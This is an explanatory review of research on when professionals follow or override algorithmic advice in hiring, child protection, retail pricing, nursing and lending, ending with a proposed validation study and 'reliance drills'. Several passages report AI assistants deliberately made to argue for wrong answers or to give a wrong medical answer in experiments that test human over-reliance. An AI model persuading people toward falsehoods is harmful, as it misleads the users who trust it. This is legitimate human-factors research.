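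Participants read a job description for a human resources manager and two short résumés, one of which was clearly a better match on paper. Some received no advice. Others received a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm made by a fictitious start-up. The recommendation favoured either the suitable or the unsuitable applicant. Participants chose the applicant they thought was better, scored both out of ten, and rated how much they trusted the recommendation on a nine-point scale.

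These are the results when the advice was wrong, with the average trust calculated from the article's regression results:

| Source of the wrong advice | Average trust (out of 9) | Ranked the unsuitable applicant first |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 36% |
| Human expert | 6.9 | 40% |
| Algorithm | 6.5 | 55% |

Recruiters trusted the expert more than the algorithm but followed the algorithm more. Wrong advice from the algorithm raised the share who chose the unsuitable applicant by about 20 percentage points, while wrong advice from the expert had no detectable effect on their decisions. Correct advice from the algorithm didn't significantly improve the suitable applicant's scores relative to the other applicant's.

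Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call the result paradoxical and write that recruiters considered the algorithm's wrong recommendation unreliable but let it influence them. The trust ratings don't fit that description. Recruiters' average trust in the wrong recommendation was 6.5 out of 9, well above the middle of the scale and almost the same as for the algorithm's correct advice (6.6). Most recruiters apparently didn't notice the error. They trusted the algorithm a little less than the expert, but that doesn't mean they distrusted it.

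The comparison is also between groups, since no recruiter rated both sources, so it doesn't show whether the recruiters who trusted the algorithm most were the ones it misled. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux examined this too, and found that each additional point of trust was associated with about 31% higher odds of choosing the unsuitable applicant the algorithm had recommended. This was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful relationship. If the estimate were correct, three more points of trust would more than double the odds.

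It is not entirely clear who was in that analysis. According to the text, it covers the 156 recruiters who received wrong advice from the algorithm, but the results table lists 287 observations, which is the number of recruiters who received any advice from it. Participants also rated their trust after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect a wish to justify a choice they had already made.

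More than a third of recruiters preferred the unsuitable applicant even without advice, so not everyone who agreed with the algorithm was misled by it. Some may also have assumed that its recommendation reflected something in the résumé that they had missed, which isn't unreasonable with a tool they had never used. The advice was wrong but not discriminatory, so the experiment doesn't measure willingness to correct bias.

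### An assistant that people rated poorly and still followed

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a stated intention. After the task, they asked participants how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The article calls this the assistant's reliability.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of these with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their answer after each conversation. For one group, the assistant argued for a wrong answer in the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer and persuaded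 61% of the group, although they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

The article's abstract gives a much lower figure, 21%, for an unhelpful assistant when students received feedback. That comes from the third experiment, which used a different kind of final question:

| | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Final question | One the student was least sure about | The correct answer the student was surest of |
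| Average confidence beforehand | 21% | 95% |
| The assistant's final answer | Correct for about half of the students | Always wrong |
| Expected to switch by chance | About 40% | About 3% |
| Persuaded by an assistant with a bad record | 61% | 21% |
| Persuaded by an assistant with a good record | 95% | 67% |

Students who are guessing have little to lose by switching, so the baseline for the 61% is 40%, not zero. In the third experiment, switching meant giving up a correct answer they felt sure of. Far fewer switched (21%), and that rate was not significantly above chance. The two results are compatible and suggest that people's opinion of an adviser matters less when they have no firm view of their own.

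The first experiment also separates the two kinds of gap. Students rated the assistant with a good record as more reliable (4.1, against 2.5 for the other) and followed it more often, so ratings and behaviour moved in the same direction. But they followed the lower-rated assistant much more often than its rating would suggest. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the students who gave the lowest ratings were the hardest to persuade.

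In the second experiment, students received no feedback. The assistant with a perfect record persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. Students nevertheless rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been dimly aware of the problem without acting on it. They also suggest that students' earlier reliance on the assistant may have shaped their ratings. Either way, someone who read only the ratings would have wrongly expected students to behave differently with the two assistants.

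The 2.5 rating is still a poor substitute for an intention to override. Students gave it after the last decision, so it couldn't predict that decision, and they may have taken "real situation" to mean something more serious than a physics puzzle. A person can sensibly follow an adviser they doubt on an unimportant question but refuse to on a loan.

### Why trust ratings don't settle the question

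The mismatch can also run the other way, with a large difference in trust but no clear difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They rated AI advisers as much more trustworthy than human ones (d = 0.92). But average donations were £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When advisers named an amount, both kinds suggested about £36, so trusting one kind more gave participants little reason to donate differently.

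These results, along with Wilson and colleagues' finding that people who rated biased advice as poor still followed it, are a good reason not to use trust ratings instead of observing decisions. They are much weaker evidence about scenario questionnaires, because a trust rating is not an intention to override. By Ajzen's standard, a general opinion should predict a specific act only weakly, so the failure of trust ratings to predict decisions doesn't show that a stated intention such as "I would approve this loan" would also fail.

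Testing whether stated intentions predict behavior would require a scenario score and later override decisions from the same professionals, and none of these studies has both. Oelrich compared different people. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux studied professionals but asked them about trust. Jones and colleagues studied students and asked them for something like an intention only after they had made the decision.

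The intensive-care study by Festor and colleagues came closest to testing whether stated intentions predict behaviour, because the same doctors both said whether they would stop an AI's recommendation and chose the doses themselves. But they did both for the same simulated patient, within minutes. A bank that gives its officers a questionnaire wants to predict what they will do with applicants they meet months later.

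## What happens to overriding inside organisations?

Override records show what staff did with real cases when their own jobs were involved. Researchers have analysed these records, or similar logs, from a child-protection agency, a recruitment firm and a fashion retailer. Staff at all three often decided against the software or ignored it, but only some of these departures clearly improved the result.

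### Child-protection calls in Pennsylvania

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for its child-protection hotline. The score predicts whether a child will enter care or be reported again. Hotline workers see the score and decide whether the county should investigate. If the predicted risk of entering care is 18 or higher, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", but workers can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

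*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports to the hotline. Workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory.

A technical fault had caused the tool to miscalculate its inputs for some families and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had treated these families differently. Workers declined 43% of the cases that the tool had mistakenly marked as mandatory.

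Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

This is some of the best evidence that professionals make warranted overrides at work. The workers could have done so without noticing the fault, because they had also heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, along with the workers' experience of deciding without a score. A loan officer who sees only the software's summary of an application would have much less information to judge by.

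The fault was a technical error, though, so the evidence doesn't concern discrimination. It also doesn't show that every override was right, since a family with a correct score of 17 may need an investigation just as much as one with 18.

### Did the workers correct a racial bias?

Another group of researchers asked whether Allegheny's workers made the tool's decisions less racially unequal. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated their original analysis. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the tool rated as high-risk:

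| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparity. The comparison supports this, although part of the difference arises because more children of both races would be investigated under the hypothetical policy. The gap was also smaller in relative terms when workers decided. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated, and would have been 36% more likely if the tool had decided.

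But the gap was almost the same before workers had the tool. They may have recognised that the scores were unfair to Black families and corrected for it, or they may have kept deciding much as before. Only the first would show the willingness to correct bias that a questionnaire is meant to measure, and we can't tell from the record which happened.

It is also unclear whether the workers' decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it would have been 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about accuracy, partly because an investigation can affect the outcome the tool is supposed to predict.

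A randomised trial in another American county provides stronger evidence about results. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult a risk score, which they were free to disregard. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

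Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Yet the teams did not investigate more families, either overall or among those with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool drew attention to information it didn't contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself and they had to infer what would have happened if it had. Still, the trial is a reason not to judge a tool by how often staff agree with it. An auditor who checked only whether teams investigated more high-scoring families would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

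### Recruiters who skip the recommendations

At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters see a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job but don't have to use it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 of these jobs (37%) and searched the CV database themselves.

The study measures gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database whom a recruiter contacts by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to hear about the job:

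| Who chooses the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations | 0.85 |

The study concludes that recruiters and software together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters chose when to use the software, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed to fill. The software's own lists had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used them and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where recruiters skipped them. The software's lists for the two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters did anything, which could account for most of the 0.04 difference between the recruiters' results.

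Recruiters' advantage over the software alone is much clearer, because it appears in both sets of jobs and is at least 0.13. But search results at Jobindex hide candidates' names, photos and gender, so recruiters had little opportunity to favour women deliberately before they opened a CV. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, whatever their qualifications for the job, so a lower ratio doesn't always mean unfair treatment.

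### Country managers at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara has software that recommends price cuts during its end-of-season sales, and a manager for each country makes the final decision. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised revenue from these sales by 5.8%. Zara then gradually introduced it in other countries and expected managers to follow its recommendations, especially since their pay rose with revenue.

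Managers at Zara often overrode the prices that software recommended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analysed 374,366 pricing decisions from seven sales campaigns in *Believing in Analytics*. In the winter 2010 campaign, managers departed from the recommendation in 39.0% of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores and 53.6% in countries where franchise partners ran them. Most of these managers set a lower price than the software recommended. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

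Before the software was introduced, managers tried to sell nearly all their stock by the end of the sales. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean keeping prices up and leaving some clothes unsold. Managers seem to have kept their old aim, since they overrode the recommendation more often the longer the remaining stock was likely to last.

These overrides probably cost Zara money, but it is hard to tell how much. IESE Business School's summary of the research, *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), reports that managers who overrode the recommendations more often brought in less revenue. Weak demand could explain part of this, because it lowers revenue and also leaves managers with more unsold stock, which encourages overrides. The pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good on average, though some overrides may still have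 been right.

Zara tried to change the managers' behaviour by changing what they saw on the screen. It first added a measure of revenue, which had no detectable effect. A year later, it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' agreement with the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries.

The franchise managers who had agreed least with the software increased their agreement by 15 points, while those who had agreed most reduced theirs by 5. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

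### What a high or low override rate means

Suppose a bank's loan software makes 1,000 recommendations and officers override 20 of them, a rate of 2%. If those 20 were the only wrong recommendations, the officers caught every error. But if 200 were wrong and the officers chose which 20 to override at random, they let about 196 wrong recommendations through.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. Hospital software warns doctors when a new prescription might interact badly with another drug. If 950 of 1,000 warnings concern harmless combinations, a careful doctor will dismiss 95% of them, and the hospital should improve the warnings. But doctors who get used to dismissing warnings may also dismiss some of the 50 that matter. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an electronics company whose staff overrode their stock-planning software more than 80% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't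 show whether the problem was the staff or the software.

Court records show that overrides can make decisions worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a finding by Angelova and others that 90% of the judges in one bail court did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's research on risk scores in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the scores more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

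In Kentucky, then, overriding was a source of racial inequality. An employer that encouraged overriding without checking whom it helped could make discrimination worse.

Overrides seem most useful when people have information that the software lacks. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. Overrides could also do harm when managers responded to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. This fits the contrast between Allegheny, where workers had heard the call, and Zara, where managers mostly applied an old rule of thumb.

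### Permission and a way to override

Some professionals can't override, however willing they are. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. Of these nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Here is what those nurses, about 250 people, said about overriding the algorithm:

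| Could the nurse override it? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 17% |
| Only with permission from a doctor or supervisor | 34% |
| No | 31% |

The union campaigns against the way hospitals are introducing AI, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The figures also reflect what nurses believe they are allowed to do, which can differ from the hospital's policy.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described such a case to *The Wall Street Journal*. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because it didn't take his leukaemia into account. But she believed she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative.

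The hospital replied that the blood test was recommended but not compulsory, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". Beebe and the hospital may both be honest, because a ward's routine can discourage what policy allows. In Ajzen's terms, Beebe's perceived control was low, whatever her actual control was. If a questionnaire had asked whether she would skip the blood test, she might well have said no, and researchers could have mistaken her view of the rules for a lack of willingness.

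National Nurses United later surveyed more than 2,300 of its members. Among nurses whose hospitals used devices to assess things like pain and wounds from images or sound, 29% said they couldn't change the results. Where software predicted a patient's outcome or risk of complications, 40% said they couldn't modify the score. A nurse who can't change a score may still be able to treat the patient differently. But half of the respondents said their employer used software to work out how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need, and an individual nurse can't make up for a staff shortage if the software's estimate is too low.

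TechDispatch treats the authority to override and a working mechanism for doing so as separate requirements. A recruiter may have the right to reject a ranking but no button for doing it, or may have a button that the manager has told everyone not to use. Even people with both may not know when they should override, and HR and banking professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for guidance on this.

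Requiring permission to override a recommendation doesn't always stop people from doing it. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation, and they still declined a third of these investigations. Approval is probably easier to get when the supervisor is in the same office and regards disagreement as part of the job. The same rule may effectively prevent a nurse from overriding a recommendation if it means finding a busy doctor during a night shift.

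### Time

De-Arteaga and colleagues report that earlier research found complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on software. The usual explanation is that accepting a recommendation takes seconds, while checking it can take much longer.

Zara's records suggest that a heavy workload can also have the opposite effect. When a group of products had one more price to set, managers in countries with Zara-owned stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software. Franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely to override it, although the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers let the software do the extra work, while the others returned to an old shortcut of giving different products the same price so that they had fewer to set.

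People who are short of time therefore seem to choose whatever takes the least effort. Agreeing with the software is clearly easier for a loan officer who must write a report to approve a refused loan, but overriding it may be easier for a manager with a familiar rule of thumb.

Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* suggests this as one reason the gender balance varied from month to month. When recruiters searched without recommendations, the candidates they contacted were more gender-balanced (0.81) than those they saw in the search results (0.69). This is consistent with closer attention leading to fairer choices. But the study did not randomise the time spent on each job, and busy months may also bring different kinds of jobs.

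TechDispatch advises organisations to give people enough time for review. Respondents to an online questionnaire usually have as much time as they want and no queue of other cases waiting.

### Blame

Someone who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but someone who wrongly overrides a recommendation has made a visible personal mistake. According to Almog, Albright found evidence that algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame in this way. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice lacks that protection if the defendant then commits a crime.

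Following an algorithm's recommendation doesn't always protect professionals from blame. Castillo (2023), who headed National Nurses United, told US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that AI companies and healthcare employers regularly use clinicians' right to override as a reason to hold them liable for harm to patients. Castillo added that they also limit clinicians' ability to understand the software. On this account, a nurse can get in trouble for accepting bad advice as well as for overriding good advice.

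TechDispatch cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Fear of blame discourages overriding when an employer punishes a mistaken override more severely than a mistaken acceptance. If employers blamed staff equally for both mistakes, that fear would not necessarily discourage overriding, and it might encourage people to check more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention earlier research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias.

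It is hard to say how often nurses face discipline for overriding software. Castillo and Beebe describe the threat but give no figures. The threat alone may deter nurses from overriding, and those it deters never find out whether they would have been punished. In its submission to the White House's science office, National Nurses United (2023) asked for rules that would let clinicians override software when clinically appropriate "without threat of discipline or discharge".

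### Targets and incentives

An employer can also discourage overrides without mentioning them. If a bank pays its officers by the number of applications they process, an officer who spends an hour on one doubtful refusal loses money. National Nurses United argues in its submission that hospitals press staff to follow software rigidly to cut costs. This is plausible, but the claim comes from a union that negotiates wages with hospitals.

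There is little direct evidence about targets that reward agreement with an algorithm. The Zara study provides an indirect test. Managers' pay depended on revenue, which the software was designed to maximise, so they had a financial reason to agree with it, but they still overrode it in a large share of cases. Their weekly reports had always emphasised how much stock they had sold, and they usually aimed to sell at least 90%. This measure apparently influenced them more than revenue did.

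This suggests that a bank can't get officers to correct biased refusals just by paying them for it. If their screens show the length of the queue but not how applicants from different groups fare, officers will probably concentrate on the queue.

### Concern for how one looks

People also care what others think of them when no money or promotion is involved. Almog tested whether this concern affects the use of AI advice with 220 Americans recruited through Prolific. They looked at 50 blurred images and chose what each one showed from a list of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". They then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. Almog had told them, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time. They could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer in a randomly chosen round was correct.

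All participants had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them also knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average:

| | Ordinary call | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 79% | 72% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |
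| Felt uncomfortable about the call | 27 of 110 people | 42 of 110 people |

Participants who expected the review rejected more good advice. Across all rounds, they switched 4.5 percentage points less often and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, so every ten additional rejections meant about six fewer correct answers. This happened even though the researcher was a stranger, the review did not affect their pay, and the script was neutral.

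In this experiment, concern for appearances made people override more, and the additional overrides were mostly mistakes. Almog acknowledges that such concerns could also make people override less. Always following the AI may make someone look lazy, but never following it may make them look unable to adapt. A loan officer might therefore override too much in a team that is proud of its own judgement, or too little in one that is proud of its new software.

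The participants weren't professionals, and identifying a blurred bear is a poor measure of an officer's expertise. Being observed may matter more when the task reflects a person's competence and the observer is a colleague. But it may matter less, because colleagues see many decisions and don't usually discuss each other's switching rates on a video call.

UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers each evaluated a hypothetical employee. They could use an algorithm's rating of the employee's relationships with customers. About 60% used the rating when it was high, and 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging the manager's relationship with the employee.

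The researchers also let some managers adjust the algorithm. Letting managers change the final rating did not make them more likely to use a low rating. When managers could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used the low rating. Lin, Cheng and Humphreys attribute this to managers feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked. The percentages are imprecise because there were six combinations of rating and type of adjustment, with about 40 managers in each if the groups were equal.

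These managers abandoned the algorithm because following it was uncomfortable, whereas for Beebe following the alert was the safe choice. An employer who looked only at override rates might admire the managers' independence and worry about Beebe's deference, even though she was right about her patient and the managers may only have been avoiding an awkward conversation.

### The personal cost of overriding

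Economists would describe all these obstacles as costs. A person overrides when the expected benefit, including the benefit to others, is greater than the expected cost to that person. For a loan officer who is considering whether to approve a loan that the software recommends refusing, this can be written as:

a × [p × B − (1 − p) × L] > E + (1 − p) × K₁ − p × K₂

On the left is the good that the override is likely to do:

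- *p* is how likely the officer thinks it is that the recommendation is wrong
- *B* is the benefit to others if it is wrong and the officer approves the loan
- *L* is the loss to others if it was right after all
- *a* is how much the officer cares about other people's gains and losses compared with their own

The right-hand side is the burden on the officer. *E* is the effort, *K₁* is the blame for a mistaken override, and *K₂* is the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation. *K₂* has a minus sign because overriding avoids this blame.

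Suppose the officer is 80% sure that the refusal is wrong, the benefit would be worth €1,000 and the loss €1,500. The officer cares about a euro for someone else as much as ten cents of their own. The left side is then 0.1 × (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,500) = €50. Whether the officer overrides depends on the bank, as these invented costs show:

| Conditions at the bank | Cost to the officer | Decision |
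|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box (€1), no blame | €1 | Override |
| Two-page report (€60), no blame | €60 | Accept |
| Ticking a box, €400 of blame for a mistaken override only | 1 + 0.2 × 400 = €81 | Accept |
| Ticking a box, €400 of blame for either mistake | 1 + 0.2 × 400 − 0.8 × 400 = −€239 | Override |

The officer's values and opinion of the recommendation are the same in all four rows. A bank that wants officers to correct more biased refusals could therefore achieve more by shortening the report or changing how it assigns blame than by looking for officers with stronger principles.

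A scenario that doesn't mention the burden of overriding sets the right side to zero. Any officer who cares about others, whether slightly or a great deal, will then say they would override if they are at least 60% sure the recommendation is wrong, because that is where the expected benefit and loss to others balance. If overriding requires the two-page report, the officer in the example would need to be 84% sure. When a survey asks how confident people need to be before they override, as Mahdavi and colleagues' survey of cardiologists did, the answers can therefore be too low if the question leaves out the burden of overriding.

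Researchers can include the drawbacks of overriding in the scenario, as the loan questionnaire does with its report and the conversation with the manager. The performance-rating experiment suggests that this has some effect, since managers avoided low ratings even for an employee who didn't exist. But respondents only imagine these drawbacks, so an officer can say they would write the report without spending any time on it.

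## How can a questionnaire be tested against real decisions?

The most direct test is to score professionals on the questionnaire, observe their decisions some weeks later, and check whether those with higher scores corrected more bias. None of the studies described so far did this. Here is how a bank and an outside research team could do it, again with invented details.

### A validation study, step by step

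Before collecting any data, the researchers publish what they will count as success. The main outcome is the share of biased recommendations that each officer overrides, called warranted overrides. They count unwarranted overrides separately, because officers who distrust every recommendation would score well on a combined total.

In January, the officers answer the questionnaire, which covers several scenarios. They also report how much they trust the software, how long they have worked in lending and whether their manager would let them override it. These answers are collected for comparison, because a few simple questions might predict overrides just as well as the scenarios. *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 study of people who review AI-generated suggestions, reports that attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors did.

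To check whether answering the questionnaire changes later decisions, the researchers give some officers an unrelated questionnaire instead and compare how often the two groups override the algorithm's recommendations.

In March, the officers decide 40 loan applications on their usual screens. Experts working independently classified the recommendation as biased in 10 cases, inaccurate but not biased in 5, and sound in 25. The invitation describes a study of lending decisions without mentioning bias, and the researchers explain the full purpose afterwards. Officers can also ask for reasons or report a concern, and anyone who overrides a recommendation has to write the justification the bank normally requires.

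The order of the cases matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The loan task could also start with sound recommendations, since officers at work have usually seen many of these before they see a biased one.

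Officers should do the task under supervision and without a chatbot, because a chatbot might point out the bias to an officer who pasted in the applications. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) gave a current commercial model drafts containing errors, along with the source material, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

Over the following year, the researchers link the scores to override records, if the law allows it and the officers consent. The outside team should keep the individual scores and give the bank only group results. Otherwise, officers may answer with their employer in mind, or take part because they are afraid to refuse.

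The records won't show which recommendations were biased, so reviewers who don't know the officers' scores or decisions would have to judge a random sample, including recommendations that officers accepted. If 2% of recommendations are biased, 100 cases per officer would contain only about two biased ones. The records can help show whether the task resembles real work, but the 40 prepared cases have to be the main test.

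### Results that would count against the questionnaire

The researchers then correlate the willingness scores with both kinds of override:

| Correlation with warranted overrides | Correlation with unwarranted overrides | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | High scorers correct more bias without rejecting more sound advice |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | High scorers override more of everything |
| 0 | 0 | The score doesn't predict overriding |
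| 0 | 0.3 | High scorers make more mistakes and correct no more bias |

Only the pattern in the top row supports treating the score as a measure of willingness to correct bias. Even then, the questionnaire would add nothing if the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust, experience and perceived permission. If permission alone explained the result, the bank would do better to clarify its rules than to measure its officers' willingness.

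### How many people the study needs

A study with too few people can easily miss a real relationship. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of a given size if it exists. They also usually set a 5% significance level, which limits the chance of a false alarm if there is no correlation. A standard approximation for the number of people is:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / f]² + 3, where f = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

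The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a correlation of 0.2, f is 0.203 and n is about 194. Smaller correlations require many more people:

| Correlation to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

These people must complete both the questionnaire and the task. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to start with 278 officers to end up with 194. They may need more if many officers share a branch, because colleagues with the same manager tend to behave alike.

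Even 194 people would give only a rough estimate. If the observed correlation were 0.2, the 95% range would run from about 0.06 to 0.33. An observed correlation of zero would be informative, because its range of −0.14 to 0.14 would exclude 0.2.

Recruiting this many professionals is feasible. Fortune (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group study in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals assessed a workplace document with multiple errors.

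### How existing studies record reliance

The bank's researchers would also have to choose how to record good and bad decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on "appropriate reliance", which broadly means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They found three competing definitions:

- Ten studies compared people's final decisions with the advice. Accepting wrong advice counted as over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance.
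- Ten focused on cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first decision, and asked whether the person then made the right choice.
- Two asked whether the technology's influence on decisions was beneficial or harmful.

The same officer can score very differently under these definitions. Suppose an officer decides the 10 biased cases before seeing the recommendations, wrongly refusing six loans and approving four. The software recommends refusing all 10. The officer keeps the six refusals and changes one of the four approvals to a refusal. Seven of the 10 final decisions now match the biased advice, an over-reliance rate of 70%. But the officer rejected the advice in three of the four cases where it differed from the initial decision, or 75%. A validation study should report both rates, because the first describes what happened to the applicants and the second is better evidence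 of whether the officer will override the software.

Twenty of the 22 studies recorded a decision before showing the advice. This helps researchers tell whether the advice changed a decision or just happened to match it, but loan officers may see the recommendation as soon as they open an application. Researchers could record a decision before showing the advice in half of the cases and show the advice from the start in the other half.

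Sixteen of the studies recorded the accuracy of final decisions, the most common measure. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely examined people's ability to contest or change the AI's assistance, so these studies offer little guidance on measuring whether people challenge it. Their definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the advice is correct, and someone still has to identify which errors are discriminatory.

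### Planting mistakes during ordinary work

Participants in a validation study know that researchers are watching. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people during their ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation plants mistakes in AI assistance and checks whether staff reject them. The organisation decides what mistake to plant, assesses the risks, runs the drill, looks for harm and then corrects over-reliance, starting with a simple warning.

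The main example is a tool that drafts doctors' replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error, and the email system would stop doctors from sending anything during the drill. If a doctor tried to send the faulty draft, the organisation would flag the doctor as potentially over-reliant and explain the mistake.

Hunter and colleagues expect drills to help organisations target training, satisfy regulators, reassure business partners and perhaps get cheaper insurance. But drills at this frequency would not measure one doctor's detection rate precisely. A doctor who handled 40 drafts a day would get one with a planted error about once every five weeks. If the doctor caught eight of the ten errors planted over about a year, their true detection rate might be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

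In a drill, ignorance may also look like over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. But a doctor who accepts a wrong dose may not know the right one, and finding out requires a comparison with the doctor's unaided work. Also, if a drill plants only mistakes, someone who rejects every draft will pass. Peh and colleagues avoid this in their test by also requiring candidates to leave correct content alone.

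Creating the mistakes can be difficult. Peh and colleagues' model refused to state a falsehood in all five attempts, so they used code to insert errors into its replies. Hunter and colleagues, however, used a simple instruction to make GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, give a wrong answer to a medical question it usually got right.

#### Risks and ethical limits

A drill must be unannounced to be realistic, but a mistake that nobody catches could harm someone. Hunter and colleagues suggest avoiding emergencies, letting staff suspend drills, and running drills only in a training environment when the stakes are too high, as in nuclear command. They also warn that drills could make employees anxious, encourage them to reject good advice, or lead them to use unmonitored AI tools. They recommend debriefing staff after each drill and monitoring morale.

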